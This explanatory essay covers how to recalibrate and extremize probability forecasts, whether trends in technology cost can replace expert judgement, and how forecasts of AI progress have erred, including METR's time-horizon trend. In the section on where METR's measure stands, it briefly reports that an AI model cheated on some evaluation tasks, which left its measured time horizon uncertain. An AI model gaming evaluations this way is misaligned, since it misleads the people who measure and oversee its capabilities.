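An analyst draws a *calibration curve* by grouping resolved forecasts with similar probabilities, then plotting the share of events that happened in each group against the group's average forecast. The points lie close to the diagonal if the forecaster is well calibrated.

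If the points lie above the diagonal at every probability, the forecaster leans toward "no", because events happen more often than the forecaster expects. A forecaster is overconfident if events given a 10% chance happen 20% of the time and events given a 90% chance happen 80% of the time. A forecaster is underconfident if events given a 20% chance happen 10% of the time and events given an 80% chance happen 90% of the time.

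Small groups make the curve unreliable. If 20 independent events each have a true probability of 10%, there is about a one-in-eight chance that none will happen and about the same chance that four or more will.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that resolve "yes", is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Analysts therefore also measure accuracy, usually with one of two scores. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The *log loss* is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

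### Slope and intercept

The most common correction is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds.

Analysts usually fit the recalibration line by logistic regression, which finds the intercept a and slope b that make the known outcomes most likely. The line resembles the Mincer–Zarnowitz line for inflation forecasts, and in both cases a well-calibrated forecaster has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

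The slope b corrects over- or underconfidence. With an intercept of 0, a slope of 2 moves 70% to 84% and 30% to 16%, while a slope of 0.5 moves 70% to 60%. A forecast of 50% does not change. The intercept a corrects a lean toward "yes" or "no" by adding the same amount to the log odds of every forecast. Adding 0.69 raises 10% to 18%.

A straight line can't fit every calibration curve. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible, since it requires only that a higher original forecast never receive a lower corrected one. Suppose 2 of 10 events forecast at 10% happened, 1 of 10 at 20%, and 5 of 10 at 30%. The events forecast at 10% happened more often than those forecast at 20%, so the method merges the two groups and corrects both forecasts to 3 in 20, or 15%. It corrects the 30% forecast to 50%.

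The flexibility of isotonic regression requires much more data. Estimating a frequency near 20% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 64 independent questions, so a curve with ten such steps would need several hundred. Isotonic regression also corrects the lowest forecasts to exactly 0% if none of those events happened, and the log loss is infinite if a later event with a corrected forecast of 0% happens.

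### Why averages tend to be too moderate

Many published probabilities are averages of a crowd's forecasts. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why such averages are usually too close to 50%.

Averaging a crowd's probabilities can give a forecast that is too close to 50%, partly because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the best forecast is 95%, but half the crowd is too high by 2 on the log-odds scale and half is too low by 2. Their forecasts are 99.3% and 72%, which average 86%. Averaging the log odds instead gives 95%.

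The other cause also affects averages of log odds. Each forecaster sensibly allows for what they don't know, but the crowd knows more than any member. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that triples the odds. Both forecast 75%, so their average is also 75%, but the combined evidence multiplies the odds by nine and justifies 90%.

*Extremizing* moves the average further from a central value. In this example the right slope is 2 because the two forecasters have independent evidence. If both had read the same report, the right slope would be 1.

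Most crowds fall between these extremes. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) presents a model in which the total weight on a group of similar forecasters follows the formula for the effective number of errors. If the correlation between their information is 0.9, eight forecasters get a total weight of only 1.1. This weight isn't exactly the slope b, because the model doesn't use log odds, but on either scale, forecasts need less extremizing when the forecasters share more information.

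In *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) prove that extremizing a combined forecast (moving it closer to 0% or 100%) is more likely to help than to harm whenever the individual forecasts differ. Their proof uses a model that assumes every forecaster is well calibrated and the event had a 50% chance before anyone looked at the evidence.

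Extremizing has worked well on geopolitical questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a one-parameter version on forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts, and it beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) reviews later work on a tournament with more than 2,000 forecasters. The best slope was generally above 1 but sometimes below it, and experts' forecasts needed less extremizing than other participants' forecasts.

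### Away from 50%, or away from a base rate?

The usual formula moves forecasts away from 50%, which Satopää and Ungar (2015) show can be the wrong direction. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, they prove that an average of differing, well-calibrated forecasts is too close to the *base rate*, the overall frequency of the event. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have found evidence of rain, so the forecast should go up. Moving it away from 50% by doubling its log odds lowers it to 16%, whereas doubling its distance from the base rate on the log-odds scale raises it to 42%.

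If c is the log odds of the chosen centre, the rule becomes

new log odds = c + b × (old log odds − c).

This is the linear rule with an intercept of (1 − b)c. Choosing a centre of 50% therefore sets the intercept to zero, which assumes the forecasts have no lean.

Jaime Sevilla tested both centres on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021), Sevilla took the slope from a theoretical result by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, which gives a value of about 1.73 for large crowds. All the averages in the table give more weight to recent forecasts.

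| Method | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremized away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Extremized away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The result with the centre at 50% is a fair test, because Sevilla didn't fit the slope to these questions. The best slope in hindsight, 1.55, gave almost the same log loss, 0.350. The result with the centre at 36% is less convincing, because 36% is the share of these same questions that resolved "yes", which nobody knew beforehand. Sevilla found weak evidence that this share had been fairly stable, and recommends a historical centre only where the share is stable. With a slope of 1.73, moving the centre from 50% to 36% adds about 0.42 to the log odds of every forecast.

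Extremizing also mattered less than keeping forecasts up to date. The plain average had a log loss of 0.410 without the extra weight on recent forecasts.

### When the average should become more moderate

Sometimes the best correction moves an average forecast towards the base rate. Lichtendahl and colleagues describe two analysts who each look at two past loans to judge whether the next one will default. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, which implies a 50% chance of default. The first has seen two defaults and forecasts 75%. The second has seen one default and forecasts 50%, so the average is 62.5%.

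If the analysts looked at four different loans, then three of the four defaulted, and someone who knew this would forecast 67%. But if one of the defaulted loans was in both samples, the average counts it twice. In that case, only two of three loans defaulted, and the right forecast is 60%.

Lichtendahl and colleagues combined forecasts from three statistical models for defaults on about a million American mortgages and for defects in 73,000 used cars. Their method extremized the average in about 80% of cases and moderated it in the rest. The published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, used several data sets, and the method moderated the average in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data. It moderated the average much more often when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

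In the first two tests, the method's log loss was only about 1% lower than the plain average's and about 0.1% lower than ordinary extremizing's. The forecasts also came from models trained on the same data, which probably share more information than people do.

### What extremizing does to a shared lean

These arguments for extremizing assume that each forecaster is well calibrated but lacks some of the evidence. If all forecasters are biased in the same direction, averaging does not remove the bias, and extremizing can make it worse.

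Suppose a crowd repeatedly gives a 10% chance to AI milestones arriving by some date, and the milestones arrive more often than that. Doubling the log odds lowers each forecast to about 1.2%, while adding 2 raises it to about 45%. The table gives the expected Brier score of each policy for three possible arrival frequencies.

| Correction to a 10% forecast | New forecast | If 10% arrive | If 30% arrive | If 45% arrive |
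|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Double the log odds | 1.2% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Add 2 to the log odds | 45% | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Doubling the log odds makes the forecasts worse in every column. Adding 2 to the log odds is far too much if only 10% of the milestones are reached, but it is better than no correction if more than about 28% are.

Extremizing can still help the same crowd on other questions. If the crowd gives 70% to milestones that arrive 90% of the time, doubling the log odds raises the forecast to 84%. When a crowd leans toward "no", extremizing away from 50% improves forecasts above 50% and worsens those below it. An analyst who tests a slope on both kinds of forecast together could find a small average benefit and miss the lean.

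A different centre can reverse the direction. Doubling the distance from a centre of 5% raises the 10% forecast to 19%. Reaching 45% this way would require a centre of about 1.5%. That centre might be reasonable if the crowd had started that low and moved up as evidence came in, but the analyst would have to find out where the crowd started.

### Estimating a crowd's starting point

Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, estimate the forecasters' shared starting probability. They ask each person for their own probability and for a prediction of the average probability the others will give. Someone with no private evidence would give the starting probability for both.

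The analyst fits a line through the answers,

predicted average = β₀ + β₁ × own forecast,

and finds where the two are equal, at β₀/(1 − β₁). If β₀ is 0.35 and β₁ is 0.5, the starting point is 70%. An average forecast of 60% is then evidence against the event, even though it is above 50%. Tripling the log odds would raise it to 77%, but tripling its distance from 70% on the log-odds scale lowers it to 38%. The method assumes that the private evidence is on average equally strong whether the event is true or false.

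Peker and Wilkening tested this on 910 tasks, mostly true-or-false statements about subjects such as science and American football. People tended to believe the statements. The average forecast was above 50% for 416 of the 437 true statements, but also for 263 of the 473 false ones. Ordinary extremizing would push those 263 forecasts further towards "true".

Comparing the average with the estimated starting point instead gave the right direction for 433 of the false statements, up from 210. For the true statements, the number fell from 416 to 270. The share of all statements given the right direction rose from 69% to 77%, and the corrected probabilities were better calibrated than those from ordinary extremizing.

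In the published version, Peker and Wilkening (2025) stress that the method needs no past data and works on a single question, which would be valuable for new kinds of AI milestone. But they call any starting point other than 50% biased, even an accurate one, and their method doesn't correct a wrong starting point. If everyone starts at 5% and nobody has private evidence, the method leaves the average at 5%, even if such milestones arrive 30% of the time. One could detect that error from the outcomes of similar questions, but not from the crowd's answers.

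### Correcting each forecaster or the crowd

An analyst can correct individual forecasts before averaging them, or correct the average. The order makes no difference if the analyst uses the same a and b for every forecaster and averages log odds. It does matter when averaging probabilities, because the correction is nonlinear on that scale.

Han and Budescu describe a 2014 study by Brandon Turner and colleagues that compared ways of correcting and averaging forecasts, using 176 geopolitical questions and about 1,400 forecasters. One correction for everyone, combined with averaging log odds, reduced the Brier score by 27% compared with the plain average of probabilities. Averaging the probabilities first and then correcting the result reduced it by 22%.

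Separate corrections for each forecaster, shrunk towards the group's typical correction, reduced the Brier score by 28%. But they did worse than the common correction on 131 of the 176 questions, so their slight advantage came from large gains on a few. All these figures come from questions randomly left out of the fitting, so they show that the corrections work on other questions from the same period, but not that they would work on later ones.

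Fitting a correction to one forecaster requires a long record of that person's forecasts. Han and Budescu extend the log-odds rule to whole probability distributions and illustrate it with two forecasters' predictions of euro-area inflation in 2001. The best slope was 0.62 for one forecaster and 3.91 for the other. Each slope was fitted to a single outcome that was already known, so neither is a reliable guide to that person's next forecast.

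The common correction in Turner's study had a slope of about 1.16 and an intercept of about −0.7. It lowers a 50% forecast to 33% and a 10% forecast to 4%. Every question was about whether something would happen by a certain date, and most of the events didn't happen, so the forecasters had expected too much change. Applying the intercept from these questions to forecasts of AI milestones would lower them, which is the wrong direction if AI progress tends to be faster than forecast.

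### Which answer counts as "yes"

The intercept measures a lean toward slow progress only if "yes" means faster progress on every question, as it does for "Will an AI system pass this test by 2028?" but not for "Will the test remain unpassed at the end of 2028?"

Suppose half the questions in a record ask whether a milestone will arrive and half ask whether it will not. The crowd gives 10% to milestones that arrive 45% of the time, so on the reversed questions it gives 90% to events that happen 55% of the time. The combined calibration curve looks like extreme overconfidence, with a slope of about 0.09 and an intercept of zero. A correction fitted to that curve would leave a new 50% forecast that a milestone will arrive unchanged. Adding 2 to the forecast's log odds, which corrects the crowd's actual lean against arrival, would raise it to 88%.

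Forecasters can restate a 90% forecast that no system will pass a test as a 10% forecast that one will, and reverse the recorded outcome to match. A positive recalibration intercept then means that progress was faster than forecast, the same sign convention used for other errors.

### How many resolved questions are enough?

Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster has equal numbers of forecasts at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. For a logistic regression on n independent questions, standard formulas give standard errors of roughly 2.4/√n for the intercept and 2.1/√n for the slope. With 100 questions, these are 0.24 and 0.21, so the estimated slope could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4. Halving these errors takes 400 questions.

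Detecting a large lean takes far fewer questions. Suppose milestones forecast at 10% really arrive 45% of the time. With the slope held at 1, the intercept that corrects this lean is about 2, almost three times its standard error of about 0.7 after eight independent questions.

The intercept and slope are much harder to estimate together when all the forecasts are low. If a well-calibrated forecaster answers a hundred independent questions, divided equally among forecasts of 5%, 10% and 20%, the standard errors are about 1.1 for the intercept and 0.5 for the slope. Without high forecasts for comparison, it is hard to tell a general lean from underconfidence or overconfidence. The errors in the two estimates partly cancel for new forecasts between 5% and 20%, but not for one of 60%. Holding the slope at 1 reduces the standard error of the intercept to 0.32.

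Questions about AI are rarely independent, though. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred questions carry only about as much information as nine independent ones, and the standard error of the intercept rises from 0.32 to about 1.05. A lean of 2 would still be worth correcting, but applying the full estimated correction for a lean of 0.5 would, on average, make the forecasts worse.

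## Can a statistical trend replace the expert's forecast?

Recalibration needs a long record of resolved questions, and it works only while forecasters keep making the same errors. The alternative is to replace their judgement with a trend fitted to past data and extended forward. This keeps the forecasters' habitual caution or optimism out of the forecast, although someone still has to choose the trend.

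Researchers have tested the approach most thoroughly on the costs of technologies, mainly with two rules. Under *Wright's law*, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage, called the *learning rate*, whenever cumulative production (the total number ever made) doubles. *Moore's law* originally described the number of transistors on a chip, but as a general forecasting rule it means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

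### Two rules that usually agree

Suppose that a battery costs $100 when the industry has made a million of them, and that the learning rate is 20%. The cost will be $80 after two million batteries, $64 after four million and $51 after eight million. In general,

cost = 100 × N^(−0.32),

where N is cumulative production in millions. The exponent is −0.32 because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8.

The forecaster also needs a forecast of production to predict when the technology will reach any of these costs. If cumulative production grows by 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years and the cost falls by about 8% a year. Moore's law with a rate of 8% then gives the same forecast. The two forecasts differ only if production's growth rate changes. If cumulative production began to double every year, costs would fall by 20% a year under Wright's law but still by 8% under Moore's law.

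The rules can match closely, as they do for solar panels. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate that the logarithm of the price fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318. Dividing the first by the second gives an exponent of 0.38, the same as their direct estimate from Wright's law and equivalent to a learning rate of about 23%.

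### Forecasting costs that are already known

*Hindcasting* tests a forecasting rule out of sample, using past data. The researcher picks a past year, fits the rule only to earlier data, and compares the rule's forecasts for later years with the actual costs.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well, but its errors on later costs were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas.

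Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of Moore's law should be. They assume that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster estimates the constant from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years from the latest cost. The expected squared error is

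K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the rate of improvement, a mistake whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. With K = 0.15, roughly the value for solar panels, and five past changes, the typical error is 0.16 after one year and 0.82 after ten. An error of 0.82 means the forecast is wrong by a factor of 2.3. With 33 past changes, the ten-year factor falls to 1.7.

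Farmer and Lafond checked this on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They could explain the difference by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. They chose the size of the carry-over to match these errors, so the test of the forecasts' uncertainty was not fully out-of-sample.

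The forecasts had little bias, although progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied. Using more past data also improved the forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window that Farmer and Lafond report in detail. This is to be expected if rates of improvement are fairly constant. By contrast, longer records made Croushore's full corrections of inflation forecasts worse, so technology trends seem to be steadier than the biases of economic forecasters.

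Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test of Wright's law on 51 products. They gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Even so, the two rules usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Cumulative production is a running total, so it grows smoothly even when annual production jumps around, and the data rarely contain the changes in growth that would make the two rules' forecasts differ.

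### Trends against experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies, and trend forecasts generated from Wright's and Moore's laws using the data of the time, with actual costs in 2019. The tr
forecasts' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The trends' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

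But both methods underestimated progress for five of the six technologies. The researchers think the likely cause was a shift in policy and markets towards clean technology across the whole energy sector. So a trend's errors can also run in one direction. The evidence for a lasting bias is weak, though. If the six errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, at least five would fall on the same side 22% of the time. The technologies also shared policies and markets, which probably makes such a result more likely.

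Expert models greatly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of the yearly fall in solar system costs between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a fall of 23%, compared with an actual fall of about 80%.

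The 2,905 projections are much less evidence than 2,905 independent forecasts would be, because they came from only nine modelling teams, which did not intend them as forecasts. They also don't show that trends beat models, because these models commonly use a trend themselves, Wright's law. Modellers then add limits on how quickly solar power can spread and "floor costs" below which its cost can't fall. Way and colleagues found that actual costs had repeatedly gone below these floors. Human judgements about where the trend would stop caused at least part of the pessimism.

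Some technologies are too new to have a trend. For these, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* recommends asking experts about something they judge better than future costs. In a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, experts rated how complex a technology's parts were and how much customisation they needed. The researchers then assigned learning rates based on older technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

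### Selection, causation and breaks

These tests make trends look more reliable than they are, because researchers mostly chose technologies that had improved. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They judged this from each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten would probably be dropped, even though extending the first decade's trend would have given a wrong forecast. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation.

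Another objection is that causation between production and cost runs both ways. Making more panels may lower their cost, but cheaper panels also sell better, so more are made. This matters little to someone who only extends both trends, but a government that subsidises production to bring down costs could see them fall less than it expected. RethinkX describes a study of a case in which falling costs were not driving production. Growth in cumulative production explained about half of the fall in costs, and unidentified factors that changed over time explained the rest. If the same were true of a technology with an apparent learning rate of 20%, an extra doubling of production would cut its cost by only about 11%.

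Trends can also change. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds signs that the cost of space launches has fallen faster with experience since 2010. It projects a drop from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040 if the mass sent to orbit keeps growing at its average rate since 2010. A trend fitted before 2010 would have missed this acceleration, and fitting one now means assuming that it will last. Forecasts also depend on the form of the rule. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts for equipment that makes hydrogen from water can differ materially at the same learning rate, depending on how far experience with one design or in one region lowers costs elsewhere.

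### A trend for AI

The most widely used trend in AI capabilities comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. METR times skilled people on software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% *time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes. Extrapolating time horizons by date is a version of Moore's law, because the forecast depends on the date and not on how much money or computing power developers use.

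Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, compared such extrapolations with her own judgement in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. She had started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised the result slightly.

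Weeks later she worked out what the published trends implied. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after a year it is

5 × 2^(12/d) hours.

METR's data gave three values of d, depending on the years used. The last column of the table starts the trend on 24 November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out. Cotra says she should have used that start date.

| Years used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at end of 2026, starting 1 January | Starting 24 November |
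|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Two of the three trends exceed the level Cotra had given a 20% chance, so either would have corrected much of her caution. But the data aren't enough to show which trend to use. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, a rate estimated from a single yearly change adds as much variance to a one-year forecast as a year of new shocks, while a rate estimated from six changes adds a sixth as much. The long record is therefore the best choice if the pace has been constant, but the worst if the pace really increased in 2024. Cotra concluded that she would have done better to use only the latest year.

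The forecast is also sensitive to its starting point. METR first estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and lowered this to about 12 hours in March after fixing a bug. Doubling every 3.5 months from 12 hours in February gives about 100 hours by the end of the year, almost twice the figure in the table. Cotra's revised guess was more than 100 hours. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the same trend gives about 45 hours from the bottom of that range and 550 from the top.

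### Where the measure stands

METR's measure can mostly no longer show which of these forecasts was right. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's current set take people 16 hours or more. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

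The three trends that start from five hours on 1 January imply horizons of about 9, 14 and 16 hours by late June. The lowest of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is within that range, and the other two already exceed all three forecasts for December. How METR scores cheating therefore matters more than the choice of doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart of time horizons ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR had already replaced its tasks once, in January. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of 33 models on the new set, and most results fell within the earlier confidence intervals (METR, 2026). A set with much longer tasks would be harder to link to the old one, because so few existing tasks are long enough to compare.

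### Is an hour a constant unit?

Task length is a less reliable unit than the cost of a watt of solar capacity, which means much the same in every year. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and estimated how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the time a task takes a human, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted while models were advancing through the 2-to-30-minute range would exaggerate how quickly they were improving.

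Nguyen and Fithian also note that METR relied on experts' estimates for 29% of the task times, because it had no valid measurements for those tasks. The share is much higher for long tasks. Cotra reports that METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. The trend meant to replace expert judgement therefore depends on that judgement most for long tasks, where AI progress is now happening. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Their own estimates predict success on held-out data better than METR's method does.

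Cotra also points out that some long tasks are just many short ones. A person would need 83 hours to solve 10,000 easy arithmetic problems, but each one takes only 30 seconds. Many software projects that take months may similarly break down into pieces of a few weeks or less. If so, a model that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might also manage much longer projects, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability.

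### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that it was steepest on 6 June 2025, after which growth slows.

Later results have already refuted that curve. An S-curve of this kind is steepest at half its maximum. Just before Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025, the longest horizon was only about two hours, so the curve's maximum can't be much above four hours. Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12. Ge and colleagues judged the curve by its fit to the data used to estimate it, a limitation they acknowledge.

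Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the training in step-by-step reasoning that began in 2024. The second curve starts to rise as the first levels off, so together they can look like one exponential. The model's forecasts diverge from METR's trend only after about July 2026, by which time METR's tasks were too short to measure the difference. If the model is right, exponential growth continues only as long as new breakthroughs arrive in time to replace the old ones.

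Some people who accept the recent acceleration also expect it to end. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. But it forecasts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

### What a trend assumes

Extending a trend removes the expert's bias but makes the forecast depend entirely on the trend staying stable. If horizons had been doubling every 3.5 months and slowed to doubling every seven, extending the old trend would overestimate them by a factor of 3.3 after one year and 11 after two. Correcting an expert's forecast depends instead on the expert's errors staying stable, and either assumption can fail while the other holds.

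Simple trend rules have also beaten human forecasters in a tournament on AI progress. But a rule that extends the past can't predict when the trend will break, while an expert may know that a source of growth is about to run out. Once the expert adjusts the trend for that reason, any bias in their judgement can return, as it did with the floor costs for solar power. Farmer and Lafond recommend using trends and expert forecasts side by side. When the two disagree, the expert should be able to name what will change the trend and by when, so that others can check this before the date of the forecast.

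## In which direction, and by how much, have AI forecasts erred?

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI benchmark scores would rise, though one large survey's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were about right on average. They have overestimated progress on several other measures.

Most of the evidence comes from four exercises. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The website Metaculus held a larger tournament, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together subject experts and *superforecasters* (generalists with strong track records) for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest surveyed its followers about the year ahead.

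| Exercise | Who forecast | Time until the answer | AI questions with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, first year | Paid Hypermind forecasters | 9–10 months | 4 |
| Metaculus tournament | 25–100 people per question | 6 months to over 6 years | 69 of 111, by June 2023 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 superforecasters and experts | 2–3 years | 4 headline outcomes, among 38 questions on all subjects |
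| AI Digest survey | 421 volunteers | About a year | 10 of 11 |

### Large underestimates in 2021 and 2022

Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students, the best score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected 12.7%, and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, and the outcome was 68%. On the log-odds scale, the outcomes exceeded the forecasts by 1.9 for MATH and 0.5 for MMLU.

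The other two benchmarks attracted less attention. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters somewhat underestimated progress at recognising actions in videos but overestimated progress at classifying images altered to fool the system.

The size of the MATH error depends heavily on the closing date. The 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been an overestimate.

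Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be, which may have made some forecasters look more confident than they were. But the surprise wasn't due only to this limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, to forecast MATH without it, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50% in 2026.

A year later, some forecasters were more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored predictions he had registered in July 2022 for June 2023. He slightly overestimated the best MATH score, 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and underestimated the MMLU score, which fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. The MATH score was within the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low.

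Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast 2024 scores on the same two benchmarks and on QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. They also forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes.

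| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Suppose each benchmark figure is the probability the group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A well-calibrated forecaster's figures would then be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, averaging about 50%. Three independent figures would average 12% or less, as the superforecasters' did, less than 1% of the time, and 30% or less, as the experts' did, about 12% of the time. The superforecasters therefore very probably tended to underestimate progress, but the evidence that the experts did is much weaker. Both results are weakened because all three scores rose for some of the same reasons, so the figures aren't fully independent.

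### Mixed errors in the forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey covered five benchmarks, along with revenue, public opinion and several risks. The table uses results from an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; an expert solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
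| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
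| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −1.4 points |

The average error on the four benchmarks scored in percent was +6.6 points, with a standard error of about 6 points. On the log-odds scale it was +0.3, slightly less than its standard error. These four errors aren't enough to tell whether any bias remained, but they are much smaller than the errors on MATH in 2022. The forecasters' 80% ranges were also well calibrated on the benchmarks, containing the outcome 81% of the time on average across all five, compared with 58% for revenue.

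That doesn't prove that forecasters in general had learned. AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so a panel of superforecasters might still have forecast too low. But respondents who expected such machines only after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as the rest.

The forecasts also depended on when they were made. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was well below the eventual result before the announcement and somewhat above it afterward. The near-perfect figure in the table therefore combines errors in opposite directions.

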